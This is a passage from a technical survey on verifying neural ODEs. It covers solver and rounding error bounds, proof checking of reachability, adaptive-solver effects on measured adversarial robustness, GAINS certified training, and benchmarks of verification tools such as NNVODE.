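4. Add the error set to the output set (as a Minkowski sum) and check whether the result fits inside the safe set.

In the running example, the tube is [0.151, 0.6] and the remainder is ½ tanh(x)(1 − tanh²(x)). This function increases over the tube, so the error set is [0.073, 0.191]. The true differences between the two models run from 0.130 to 0.169. Adding the error set to the Euler outputs [0.020, 0.063] gives [0.093, 0.254]. This set is sound because it contains the true range [0.151, 0.232], but its lower end is slightly too low to prove that x(1) is at least 0.1.

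Splitting the initial set does not help here, because the lower end comes from a single trajectory, the one that starts at 0.4, and the smallest remainder along it. The bound is loose because we don't know the time at which to evaluate the remainder. The integral form of Taylor's theorem tightens the bound somewhat, because the error is an average of ½ f'f along the trajectory that gives early times more weight. Bounding the remainder separately over each half of the time span and averaging with these weights raises the lower end to 0.124, which proves the property.

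The averaging also matters for soundness. Sayed and colleagues state Taylor's theorem with one x\* for the whole state, but in several dimensions each component generally needs its own. The method is still sound if the error set is convex, because an average of points lies in their convex hull. Sayed and colleagues meet this condition in their experiment by replacing the error set with its bounding box.

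To verify the residual network using the neural ODE, the method adds the negated error set to the flow's reachable set. In the running example, this gives [0.151, 0.232] + [−0.191, −0.073], or about [−0.041, 0.159]. This proves that every Euler output is below 0.2, although some outputs of the flow are not.

The test case was the five-state attractor from the earlier comparison of mixed-monotone methods. Using CORA, Sayed and colleagues divided the tube into 20 time slices and bounded the error over each. The largest error in any component was 0.064. The bound of Sander and colleagues, with N = 1 and L = 3.62, multiplies this by about ten, giving 0.64.

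The older error set has about 16 million times the volume of the new one. A tenfold increase in width along each of five axes accounts for a factor of 100,000, and using the largest error for every component accounts for the remaining factor of about 160. Averaged over the axes, the older set is about 28 times as wide. With the new error set, the method proved safety in both directions, while the sets enlarged by the older bound extended well beyond the safe set. Some simulated neural ODE outputs lay outside the residual network's output set, so a proof that ignored the error would not have covered them.

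The "verification proxy" saves less work than its name suggests, because Step 1 already encloses the neural ODE's trajectories up to time 1. In the running example, that tube alone proves the property. Using the residual network makes sense if the tube is tight enough to bound the remainder but too coarse to decide the property. In the other direction, where the neural ODE stands in for the residual network, an ordinary network verifier could usually analyse the residual network directly. The method covers a single residual block, whose f does not depend on time, and Sayed and colleagues leave networks with several blocks to future work.

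### When there is no flow behind the model

All error bounds of this kind assume that the exact flow is a reasonable reference for the solver. Training can break that assumption because it adjusts the network to make the solver's output correct and never evaluates the exact flow.

No flow on a line can swap −1 and 1, but one Euler step of length 1 with f(x) = −2x maps x to −x and so swaps them. Over the same unit of time, the exact flow of f sends 1 to about 0.135 and −1 to about −0.135. A model that learned the swap through this solver would therefore no longer swap the points under a more accurate solver, and a correct proof about its exact flow would not apply to the model as computed with the Euler step.

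Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found this effect in trained classifiers. They trained neural ODEs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two synthetic tasks, using Euler's method or a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method at various step lengths, and tested them with other step lengths and solvers. Test accuracy did not clearly depend on the training step length when the same solver was used for testing. But models trained with long steps lost accuracy sharply when tested with a more accurate solver. On one synthetic task, trajectories crossed after training with steps of 1/8 but not with steps of 1/256.

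Each dataset had a critical step length below which testing with a more accurate solver no longer made a difference. The critical step was longer for the Runge–Kutta method, which makes smaller errors. Ott and colleagues used this finding to design an algorithm that adjusts the step during training. After every 50 iterations, it measures accuracy on one batch with the training solver and with a more accurate one. If accuracy drops significantly with the more accurate solver, the algorithm shortens the step, and otherwise it cautiously lengthens it. The same comparison takes little compute to run before verification, but passing it on sample inputs proves nothing about other inputs.

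Even below the critical step, the learned vector field depends on the solver used in training. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) proves that training through a fixed-step solver fits a modified equation that differs from the true one by order hᵖ for a method of order p. Suppose a model trained with one Euler step of length 1 reproduces the exact end points of the running example. Its velocity at 0.4 must be 0.151 − 0.4 = −0.249, while the true velocity is −0.380. Solving the learned equation exactly from 0.4 then gives about 0.21 instead of 0.151.

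Whether a step is too coarse depends on the product of its length and the Lipschitz constant of f. In *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026) study layers of the form h → εh + δf(h), where the ratio δ/ε corresponds to the step length. Neural ODEs without extra dimensions cannot have a critical point, which is an input where the gradient of an output is zero, such as x = 0 for x². Kuehn and colleagues prove that residual networks cannot have one either if the ratio is small relative to the Lipschitz constant, while networks with balanced channels can. The running example is exactly at the boundary between these cases. The slope of x − tanh(x) is zero at the origin, while the slope of the exact flow map there is e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

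Adding layers does not always bring a residual network closer to a neural ODE. If each layer has its own weights, the vector field must change smoothly from layer to layer for the two to converge. Sander and colleagues give a counterexample with bounded weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Each layer adds the square of its weight divided by the number of layers N, so the network adds 1 in total at any depth. A neural ODE that interpolates linearly between the weights adds only 1/3, because its weight passes through zero between each pair of layers. The gap therefore stays at 2/3 however large N is.

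The positive results all hold only under certain conditions. Avelin and Nyström (2019), in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*, proved that training a residual network with the same weights in every layer approaches training a neural ODE at a rate of 1/N, given suitable regularisation. Sander and colleagues proved the same rate for linear layers with separate weights, if the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start with similar weights.

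The latest result covers nonlinear networks with random initial weights. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, prove that after a fixed number of training steps, the outputs of a residual network with L layers are within about

1/L + √(D/(LM)) + (an error from the input and output embeddings)

of a limiting equation, up to constants and logarithmic factors. D is the dimension of the hidden state and M the number of neurons per block. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) had earlier derived a bound with an explicit dependence on D. The limit is a "mean ODE", whose velocity is an average over infinitely many random neurons. With D = M and 100 layers, the second term is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 layers. These theorems explain why the continuous picture suits deep networks in general. They don't supply an error bound for a particular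 trained model, which is what a verifier needs.

For a model trained with long steps, verifying the unrolled solver is the reliable choice. The exact flow is worth verifying if more accurate solvers give the same answers, or if the user plans to change solvers later.

### Rounding

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than solver errors. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, while the single Euler step above was off by at least 0.13. *A posteriori error analysis of round-off errors in the numerical solution* (2015) notes that analyses normally neglect rounding errors, but that these can dominate if the system is very sensitive, the time span is very long or the required accuracy is very high.

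Shorter steps increase the total rounding error because the solver takes more of them. Suppose each step in single precision adds an error of up to 10⁻⁷. In the running example, the worst-case total with N steps is then 0.328/N from Euler's method plus about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × N from rounding. This sum reaches its minimum of about 0.0005 at about 1,400 steps, and more steps would weaken the guarantee.

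Worst-case sums of this kind can be extremely pessimistic. *Trusting Computations* (2012) describes a C program that solves a partial differential equation. The simplest analysis gives a rounding error that doubles at every time step, but the actual errors largely cancel. The proof tracks this cancellation exactly, and a computer checked both this part of the proof and the convergence of the numerical scheme.

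The order of operations can matter more than the size of the errors. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, while in double precision it equals 1. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first gives 1 in both. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish soundness for the ideal, infinitely precise network from soundness for the network as it runs on a particular machine. Interval arithmetic that rounds outwards guarantees the first but not necessarily the second.

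They built networks with hidden components that detect the precision or the order of additions and change the network's behaviour accordingly. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of these networks. Earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented methods that efficiently find inputs on which two verifiers are wrong.

Szász and colleagues tested ordinary networks, but unrolling a solver produces the same kind of network. A verified property can fail by accident only when it holds by a very small margin, but someone can deliberately build a model whose verified property fails without such a small margin. A proof about a model from an untrusted source therefore has to account for the deployment hardware and software.

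### Sound methods that rest on an ordinary solver

Solver error can also enter the proof. The mixed-monotone method computes its bounds by integrating the embedding system, whose exact solution contains every trajectory. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the resulting intervals "sound over-approximations". This is true if the integration is exact or its error is bounded, but an ordinary solver provides neither an exact solution nor an error bound.

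Solving the running example's embedding system with one Euler step gives the interval [0.020, 0.063]. This interval contains none of the flow's final states, but it is the exact output set of the one-step Euler model. More generally, if the embedding and the model are solved with the same Euler steps, the computed box contains the model's outputs, provided that the step size h is small enough for xᵢ + h gᵢ to increase with xᵢ, where g is the decomposition function.

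No practical tool would take such a long step, and with a good solver the error is likely to be tiny compared with the slack in the bounds. This is also fairly easy to prove. The embedding system starts from a single point, so a validated Runge–Kutta method doesn't have to propagate an initial set and only needs to control its own errors. Methods that simulate sample trajectories, including GoTube, need a similar correction for each sample.

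### Checking the proof instead of the tool

Tools that bound every error can still contain mistakes. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) applies a remedy long standard for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The solver may be complicated and unverified, but it must output a proof that a small, trusted program checks.

For reachability, the proof consists of the flowpipe and some data from the calculation. It includes a Taylor model for each time step and the regions where that model is supposed to hold. Regardless of how the tool found these models, the checker repeats the Picard test for each step, with a small margin. It also confirms that each step's final set lies inside the next step's starting set and that the whole flowpipe satisfies the safety property.

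The proofs are written in differential dynamic logic, which is used to reason about programs that contain differential equations. Qian and Platzer show that every Taylor model that passes the Picard test with some margin has a proof in this logic. They implemented the checker in both the theorem prover KeYmaera X and Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The tests used polynomial systems from ten years of a tool competition. Three tools, Ariadne, Flow\* and JuliaReach, produced 17 certificates. The Lean checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two. Eight of the rejected certificates failed the Picard test at the first step.

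A failed test doesn't prove that the enclosure is wrong, but it led Qian and Platzer to two cases where it was, both with the equation x' = x². For starting values between 7/8 and 9/8 and a time step of 1/1024, Flow\* returned an upper bound that a real trajectory exceeds by 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and it returned SAFE for a property that this trajectory violates. The solver that JuliaReach uses returned an interval at t = 1/8 that misses the exact value, 8/7, by 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. These tiny errors don't mean that earlier results from these tools are false, but a "sound" verdict depends on the implementation as well as on the theorem.

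The Lean checker took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes for each certificate it accepted. The largest of these certificates had 134,888 steps and took up 767 MiB. The checker runs as compiled code, so its users must also trust Lean's compiler. The KeYmaera X version relies on a smaller trusted core, but it took more than seven minutes for ten steps of its easiest benchmarks and could not finish one step on most of the others in a reasonable time.

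The checker accepts only polynomial vector fields, which excludes neural networks in their usual form. Rewriting a tanh network with one auxiliary variable per hidden neuron, as described earlier, would get around this, but the initial set would then need a polynomial description that encloses the curve u = tanh(x). The benchmarks had at most seven states, far fewer than most rewritten networks would have. The certificates apply to the exact flow, so a proof about a deployed neural ODE would still need a bound on its solver's error.

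## Certified training and adaptive solvers

An adaptive solver's steps depend on the input, which makes it hard to prove properties of a neural ODE that uses one. The changing steps can also make attacks on the model fail, and for a few years this made neural ODE classifiers look more robust than they are.

### The claim of natural robustness

*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) found that neural ODE classifiers were more robust than convolutional networks to both random noise and adversarial examples. It called this robustness intrinsic and attributed it to the fact that trajectories cannot cross, so neighbouring trajectories constrain a perturbed one. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead attributed the robustness to adaptive solvers, which compare two approximations at every step and shorten the step if they disagree. It argued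 that this limits the error adversarial noise can cause.

Neither the fact that trajectories can't cross nor the solver's tolerance bounds the effect of a perturbation. The trajectories of x' = x never cross, yet they move apart exponentially. The tolerance limits the difference between two approximations that start from the same state. It doesn't limit how far apart the solutions from two different states can end, and a very accurate solver reproduces that separation. The accuracy of the expansive classifiers in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* fell quickly as the perturbation grew.

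### How an adaptive solver misleads attacks

The usual test of robustness is an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, then moves the image back within the allowed perturbation range if it has gone outside.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) at first seemed to confirm the claim. They replaced the first layer of a residual network with an ODE block whose linear part rotates the state without stretching it, and trained the model only on clean images. The model correctly classified 91.57% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.35% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar residual network trained with TRADES, a leading method of adversarial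 training (training on attacked images), reached only 76.29% and 45.24%.

Then they varied the solver, using a larger network:

| Model and solver | Clean images | 20 PGD steps | 1,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised block, Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised block, fixed-step Runge–Kutta | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised block, adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
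| Stabilised block, adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

Only the models with adaptive solvers resisted PGD. Huang and colleagues then tried two attacks that rely less on the gradient of the usual loss. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack works on the margin between class scores, and SPSA estimates an attack direction from the model's outputs alone. The model that had kept 62.35% accuracy under PGD fell to 0% under CW and 11.68% under SPSA. The TRADES network kept 39.77% under CW and 65.97% under SPSA.

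Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the solver's step lengths, which change as PGD alters the image because the solver's error estimate changes. At tolerance 0.1, the first step ended at time 0.262 after one iteration of the attack and at 0.244 after 1,000. They argue that these shifts distort the gradients that PGD follows, which would also explain why a looser tolerance made the model look more robust. This explanation is less certain than the collapse itself, because they trained each model with the solver they tested it with, so changing the solver also changed the network. Regardless of the mechanism, the 0% accuracy under CW means that every test image had a misclassified neighbour within the allowed perturbation.

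Other work confirms that the solver affects measured robustness. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) found that accuracy under attack differed even between solvers from one family of Runge–Kutta methods. Adding random noise to the solver's coefficients during training improved adversarially trained models by about half a point or less. *Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) instead looked for the cause of natural robustness in the network, and improved robustness on three image datasets by limiting the Lipschitz constant of the vector field. These results all come from attacks, so they give only upper bounds on the true robustness.

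### A continuum of step sequences

A proof has to cover every sequence of steps that the solver can take on an allowed input. The running example, x' = −tanh(x) with x(0) in [0.4, 0.6], shows how many such sequences there are. Suppose an adaptive solver integrates to T = 1 with a first step of 1/2. It compares Euler's method with Heun's method, which averages the slopes at the start and end of the Euler step. The error ratio δ is the difference between the two results divided by a tolerance of 0.05. The solver accepts the step if δ is at most 1 and otherwise retries with a shorter one.

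From a starting value of 0.4, δ is 0.86 and the solver accepts the step. From 0.6, δ is 1.09 and the solver rejects it. The switch happens at about 0.502. After a rejection, the usual update rule multiplies the step length by δ^(−1/p), where the method's order p is 2 here. From starting values above 0.502, the solver therefore retries with step lengths between 0.480 and 0.5, so the next states lie at a continuum of times. A verifier could treat the step length as an interval, but the time would then be an interval too, and both would widen with every step.

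### Restricting the step sizes

Zeqiri and colleagues solve this problem by changing the solver. GAINS, their framework for verification and certified training, uses what they call a controlled adaptive solver, which multiplies or divides the step length only by a fixed whole number α:

- If δ ≤ α^(−p), accept the step and multiply the step length by α.
- If δ lies between α^(−p) and 1, accept the step and keep the length.
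- If δ > 1, reject the step and divide the length by α.

The threshold α^(−p) works because a step α times as long has an error estimate about α^p times as large, which is still acceptable if δ was below the threshold. Apart from a shortened last step, every step length is the first length times a power of α. After two steps the controlled solver can be in at most nine states, whereas an ordinary adaptive solver can be anywhere in a region of times and step lengths.

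Ordinary solvers also compute the first step size from the input, using a division that is hard to bound tightly. GAINS instead keeps a running average of the first step sizes chosen during training and uses that average for every test input.

The modified solver takes at most α times as many steps as the original if the original never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once. On trained image classifiers with α = 2, the modified solver took more steps than the original at the same tolerance but made smaller errors. Zeqiri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy on clean or attacked images.

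### The trajectory graph

The number of step sequences is now finite but still grows exponentially with the integration time, because each step can branch three ways. GAINS avoids listing the sequences by building a graph. Each node is a pair (time, next step length) with an interval that contains every solver state that can arrive there. Paths that reach the same pair merge into one node.

With α = 2, T = 1 and a first step of 1/2, the running example takes the same first branches as the worked example in Zeqiri et al. The threshold for doubling the step is 1/4. GAINS always processes the node with the smallest time next and breaks ties by the largest step, so it processes each node only after all the nodes that lead to it.

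1. **Node (0, 1/2).** Over [0.4, 0.6], δ runs from 0.86 to 1.09. Some starting values accept the step and move to (1/2, 1/2), and others reject it and move to (0, 1/4).
2. **Node (0, 1/4).** Now δ runs from 0.21 to 0.26, on both sides of 1/4. The solver accepts the step in every case and either keeps the length, which leads to (1/4, 1/4), or doubles it, which leads to (1/4, 1/2).
3. **Node (1/4, 1/2).** All values of δ lie between 0.72 and 0.98, so the solver accepts the step and keeps the length. Only 1/4 of the time span is left, so the next node is (3/4, 1/4).
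4. **Node (1/4, 1/4).** All values of δ are below 1/4, so the solver doubles the step and arrives at (1/2, 1/2). This node already exists with the interval [0.253, 0.386], and the new arrivals fill [0.248, 0.379]. GAINS keeps the interval that contains both, [0.248, 0.386].
5. **Nodes (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4).** Both reach the final time in one step. Together they give the output interval [0.156, 0.244].

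This proves x(1) > 0.1 for the solver. The solver's true outputs fill most of [0.159, 0.240]. The graph's interval is slightly wider than the true range because GAINS propagates all of [0.4, 0.6] along every path, including starting values that would never take that path. The numbers above use the exact range of each step. With looser interval bounds on δ, more nodes split, and in the example of Zeqiri and colleagues all but the last two do.

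Unlike the exact flow, the controlled solver can produce a jump in its output and reverse the order of two trajectories. A starting value just below 0.502 ends at 0.202, and one just above it ends at 0.198, because the two follow different step sequences. Boundary propagation relies on a continuous, one-to-one map, so it would not be valid for this solver.

The number of nodes stays small because each step length occurs at no more than T/h different times, where h is the smallest step allowed, and the number of different lengths grows only with the logarithm of T/h. For the settings that Zeqiri and colleagues used in image classification (T = 1, h = 0.02 and α = 2), this gives fewer than 300 nodes. They bound the number of solver steps by the number of pairs of nodes, which grows like T² log² T. This bound is loose because no node has more than three successors.

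### Linear bounds and the merging problem

Interval bounds don't capture how the output depends on the input, so GAINS also computes linear bounds. It uses DeepPoly, which is related to CROWN and also works backwards from the output. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is already linear. If the sign can vary, DeepPoly replaces the ReLU with two linear functions that bound it from above and below.

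In a trajectory graph, the backward pass starts at the final node and follows every edge in reverse, so a node with several successors receives several upper bounds on the same output. In the running example, (0, 1/4) receives one through (1/4, 1/4) and another through (1/4, 1/2). A given input could take either path, so the analysis needs one linear function that lies above both bounds over the whole interval.

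The best such function solves a linear program with a constraint for every corner of the input box, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. Zeqiri and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the maximum as a ReLU:

max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

DeepPoly already has a linear upper bound for ReLU. Suppose the two bounds are u₁ = z and u₂ = −z, with z between −1 and 1. Then y = u₂ − u₁ = −2z lies between −2 and 2, and on that range ReLU(y) is at most 1 + y/2, which equals 1 − z. Adding u₁ = z gives the constant 1, the tightest linear upper bound on |z| over the interval. With more than two bounds, the method merges them one at a time.

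Zeqiri and colleagues compared this ReLU rule with a commercial linear-programming solver on random problems with four bounds each. The solver could only use a sample of corners, so its result needed a correction to stay sound. Its bounds were tighter up to 75 dimensions but took about 100,000 times as long to compute. In higher dimensions, the ReLU rule was faster and gave tighter bounds. One image can require several hundred of these merges in up to 512 dimensions.

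### Training against the bounds

A model that resists attacks can still be impossible to certify, because nothing in its training keeps the verifier's bounds tight. Shi and Li describe the same problem for Lyapunov functions, where verification needs a great deal of splitting if training ignores the certified bounds. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. Every step of the bound computation is differentiable, so the optimiser can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

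The ideal loss would be the worst loss over all allowed perturbations of each training input. That maximum is intractable, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it. In GAINS the loss for one input is

(1 − w) · L_std + w · L_rob + 0.01 · (width of the output box).

Here L_std is the ordinary loss on the clean input, and L_rob bounds the loss over all outputs in the box that the analysis computes. The weight w rises from 0 to 2/3 as the perturbation grows from 0 to its target size, because training on the full perturbation from the start would produce bounds too wide to learn from. For image classifiers, Zeqiri and colleagues also start with 50 epochs of training with a fixed-step Euler solver, so that adaptive steps begin only after the network has settled.

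Even with merging, the full graph takes too much computation to build for every training input, so GAINS follows only a few sampled paths, two to eight for images. Early in training it samples close to the path of the clean input, and later it spreads the samples over the whole graph. Many branches of the early graph exist only because the bounds are still loose, which is probably why this schedule worked better than sampling evenly from the start. Because of the sampling, L_rob does not bound the true worst-case loss during training, but the certificates are unaffected because the verifier uses the complete graph afterwards.

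### What GAINS certified

The image classifiers had two convolutional layers followed by one neural ODE block. The perturbation ε is the largest change to any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, and the figures are averages over three training runs on the first 1,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.15 |
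|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 88.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 80.9% | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 75.1% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 13.3% |

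The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For MNIST after GAINS training at 0.11, it is between 89.0% and 91.5%. For the adversarially trained model, it could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4%, and given the stabilised models' results under CW, the upper end is not safe to assume. Certified accuracy also falls quickly at perturbations larger than the one used in training. Training at 0.22 keeps it at 79.7% at ε = 0.2, but clean accuracy is seven percentage points lower than with standard training.

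GAINS's certified accuracy of 89.0% covers larger perturbations than the 95.75% reached by FI-ODE, the forward-invariance method of Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues. Both use a nominal perturbation size of 0.1, but FI-ODE limits the Euclidean length of the change across the whole image to 0.1, while GAINS lets each of the 784 pixels change by 0.1, which allows a length of up to 2.8.

GAINS did not scale well to colour photographs. On CIFAR-10 it reached a clean accuracy of 60.8% and certified 57.1% of images, but only for ε = 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store.

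The forecasting test used PhysioNet, a set of 8,000 intensive-care records with 35 irregularly measured quantities. A recurrent network reads the early measurements and produces a starting state, which a neural ODE carries forward to the time of the last measurement. Zeqiri and colleagues count a forecast as robust if no allowed change to the inputs raises its error above 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. For forecasts at least 24 hours ahead, with input changes of up to 0.1 (a tenth of a standard deviation for most quantities), the method certified 68.0% of forecasts after training with changes of up to 0.1 and 89.4% after training with changes of up to 0.2, compared with 0% after standard training. The average error rose only from 0.512 with standard training to 0.515 and 0.537, respectively.

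Models whose predictions change little with their inputs do well on this criterion even if they are inaccurate, and a model that always made the same prediction would pass every time. For forecasts 6 hours ahead, the model trained at 0.2 had the highest certified share at this perturbation, 93.1%, but its average error was 0.576, compared with 0.474 for standard training. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the bounds are looser in this setting because there are more input points.

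### An attack on the step sequence

A verifier cannot follow only the steps the solver takes on the clean input, because perturbations can change them. Zeqiri and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an attack that ignores the predicted class and pushes the error estimates of the first two steps towards the nearest threshold, so that the solver makes a different choice. At ε = 0.1, the attack changed the step sequence for 98.9% of images on models with standard training and 99.3% on models with adversarial training. It succeeded for 73.4% after GAINS training with perturbations of size 0.11, and for 65.2% after GAINS training with perturbations of size 0.22.

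Analysing only the steps the solver takes on the clean input would therefore be unsound for most images, even with models trained for certification. In the running example, this analysis would miss every starting value above 0.502.

### Which model the certificate covers

GAINS certifies the output of the controlled solver with its tolerance, its first step and its rule for short steps: when the step becomes too short, the solver stops enforcing its tolerance and continues with a fixed step. The certificate does not cover a model that is trained with GAINS and then run with an ordinary adaptive solver, though the two solvers' similar accuracy suggests that they will mostly agree.

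The certificate also doesn't cover the exact flow. In the running example, the graph proves that every solver output is above 0.153, but the exact trajectory from 0.4 ends at 0.151. Tightening the tolerance would bring the two closer but wouldn't bound the gap, because δ only estimates the error. This hardly matters for an image classifier, since the flow has no meaning apart from the program that computes it. But when a neural ODE models a physical process, the exact flow may be what needs verifying. Tools such as NNVODE and TNODEV analyse the flow, including on small MNIST classifiers, but don't account for the solver.

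### Certified training after 2023

The GAINS figures date from 2023 and are not the limit of what certified training can do. GAINS computes its training loss from plain interval bounds, and research on certified training for ordinary networks has continued. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) found that published comparisons of methods for ordinary networks used different training schedules and verifiers, and systematically under-tuned settings. GAINS had no earlier method of its kind to compete with, so better tuning might also improve its results, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with newer training methods.

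For neural ODEs and closely related models, most of the recent progress in certified training has been in control and robotics. The following methods all put a certificate into the loss:

- **Reachable sets.** Alongside their penalty on large reachable sets, Shen and Chou lengthen the horizon and enlarge the perturbation as training proceeds, much as GAINS does with ε. They write the algorithm for models with discrete time steps and say that it adapts to continuous time.
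- **Invariant sets.** Harapanahalli and Coogan train a controller until no face of a chosen polytope moves outwards, as described earlier.
- **Contraction.** *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with the metric in which its trajectories converge. It bounds the Jacobian with standard network verifiers and computes the logarithmic norm in the 2-norm exactly for a whole interval of matrices, where earlier methods relied on sampling or on looser bounds.

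None of these has to handle adaptive steps, because they certify either the continuous system or a model with fixed steps. GAINS is the only method covered here that proves properties of an adaptive solver's output.

Work on image classifiers has mostly returned to training for robustness without a proof for each image, though the penalties are now better founded. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) adds a loss term that encourages trajectories to converge. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) looks for the smallest weight change that limits the growth of perturbations to a chosen factor. It recommends a factor moderately above 1, because forcing perturbations to shrink lowers accuracy too much.

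*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) penalises the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which the flow stretches tiny perturbations. The exponent is the logarithm of the largest stretching factor, divided by the time span. In the running example, where the derivative of the flow map at t = 1 lies between 0.393 and 0.425, the exponent lies between −0.93 and −0.86. The method penalises only the early part of each trajectory, where the paper locates most of the vulnerability, which also saves computation. The exponent describes infinitesimal changes around one input, so a low value does not rule out an adversarial example at a finite distance.

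In *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, Yang, Jia and colleagues train a classifier with barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones, and use scenario optimisation to obtain a statistical guarantee that its robustness generalises to new inputs. Like the scenario bounds for sampled trajectories, this guarantee concerns inputs drawn from a distribution, whereas GAINS proves robustness for one given image.

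## Verification tools and their benchmarks

Many neural ODEs combine differential equations with ordinary neural network layers. An image classifier, for example, typically has such layers on both sides of its ODE block, and a verifier has to propagate a set of values through the whole model. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined a class that covers these models, the general neural ODE (GNODE), and released NNVODE, the first deterministic verification tool for it.

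### General neural ODEs and NNVODE

A GNODE is a chain of layers, at least one of which is an ODE block. An ODE block on its own is the original neural ODE, and putting a layer that adds dimensions in front of it gives an augmented neural ODE. A neural controller that steers a learned physical system is also a GNODE, because repeating the controller and the system once per control period produces a chain.

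NNVODE encloses the outputs of the first layer in a set, uses that set as the input to the second layer, and continues through the last layer. The final set is sound because if a set R contains every output of the first layer, then the image of R under the second layer contains every output of the first two layers combined, and the same holds for each later layer.

The analysis uses star sets for ordinary layers and linear ODE blocks, and CORA's zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes for nonlinear ODE blocks. For ReLU layers, the user can choose an exact method, which splits the set at every kink it crosses, or an approximate method, which keeps a single larger set. Only the approximate method is available for tanh and sigmoid layers.

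Some of these conversions lose information. Every zonotope is also a star set, so converting a zonotope to a star set after a nonlinear block is exact. But a star set that earlier ReLU layers have cut must be enclosed in a zonotope before CORA can use it, and the zonotope adds back some of the points that the cuts removed.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues first compared CORA's methods on a model of a damped oscillator with zero, one or two extra dimensions, which gave the ODE block two, three or four states. Zonotopes with fixed settings took 34, 146 and 441 seconds. Polynomial zonotopes with fixed settings took 202 and 1,574 seconds on the first two models and exceeded the two-hour limit on the third. The adaptive versions, which choose their own settings, were slower on the smallest model, at 575 and 654 seconds, and also timed out on the largest. The final sets differed so little in size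 that the difference is visible only in magnified plots. All later NNVODE tests therefore used fixed-setting zonotopes for nonlinear blocks.

### The comparison with Flow\*, GoTube and JuliaReach

The main comparison used three kinds of system without ordinary layers, because the other tools do not accept GNODEs. The spiral has two states and one hidden layer of ten neurons, and comes in linear and tanh versions. The fixed-point attractor has five states. The cartpole has twelve states, four for the cart and pole and eight for the recurrent network that balances the pole. The table gives run times in seconds, using the smallest initial set for each spiral.

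| System | Time horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, linear | 10 | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Spiral, tanh | 10 | timeout | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Attractor | 0.5 | timeout | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Attractor | 10 | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 | timeout | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 2 | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

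JuliaReach was over 20 times as fast as NNVODE on the cartpole. It produced the smallest reachable sets on every system except the linear spiral, while GoTube's were mostly the largest. But on the attractor, NNVODE was nearly four times as fast as JuliaReach over the longest time horizon.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that they are not experts on every tool. They tried three to five combinations of settings per benchmark and kept the best result. Their caution seems warranted for GoTube, which they ran with μ = 1.5, making its tubes at least 1.5 times as wide as the spread of its samples. GoTube's developers had used μ = 1.1 in their main comparison. In twelve dimensions, that difference alone multiplies the tube's volume by about 41.

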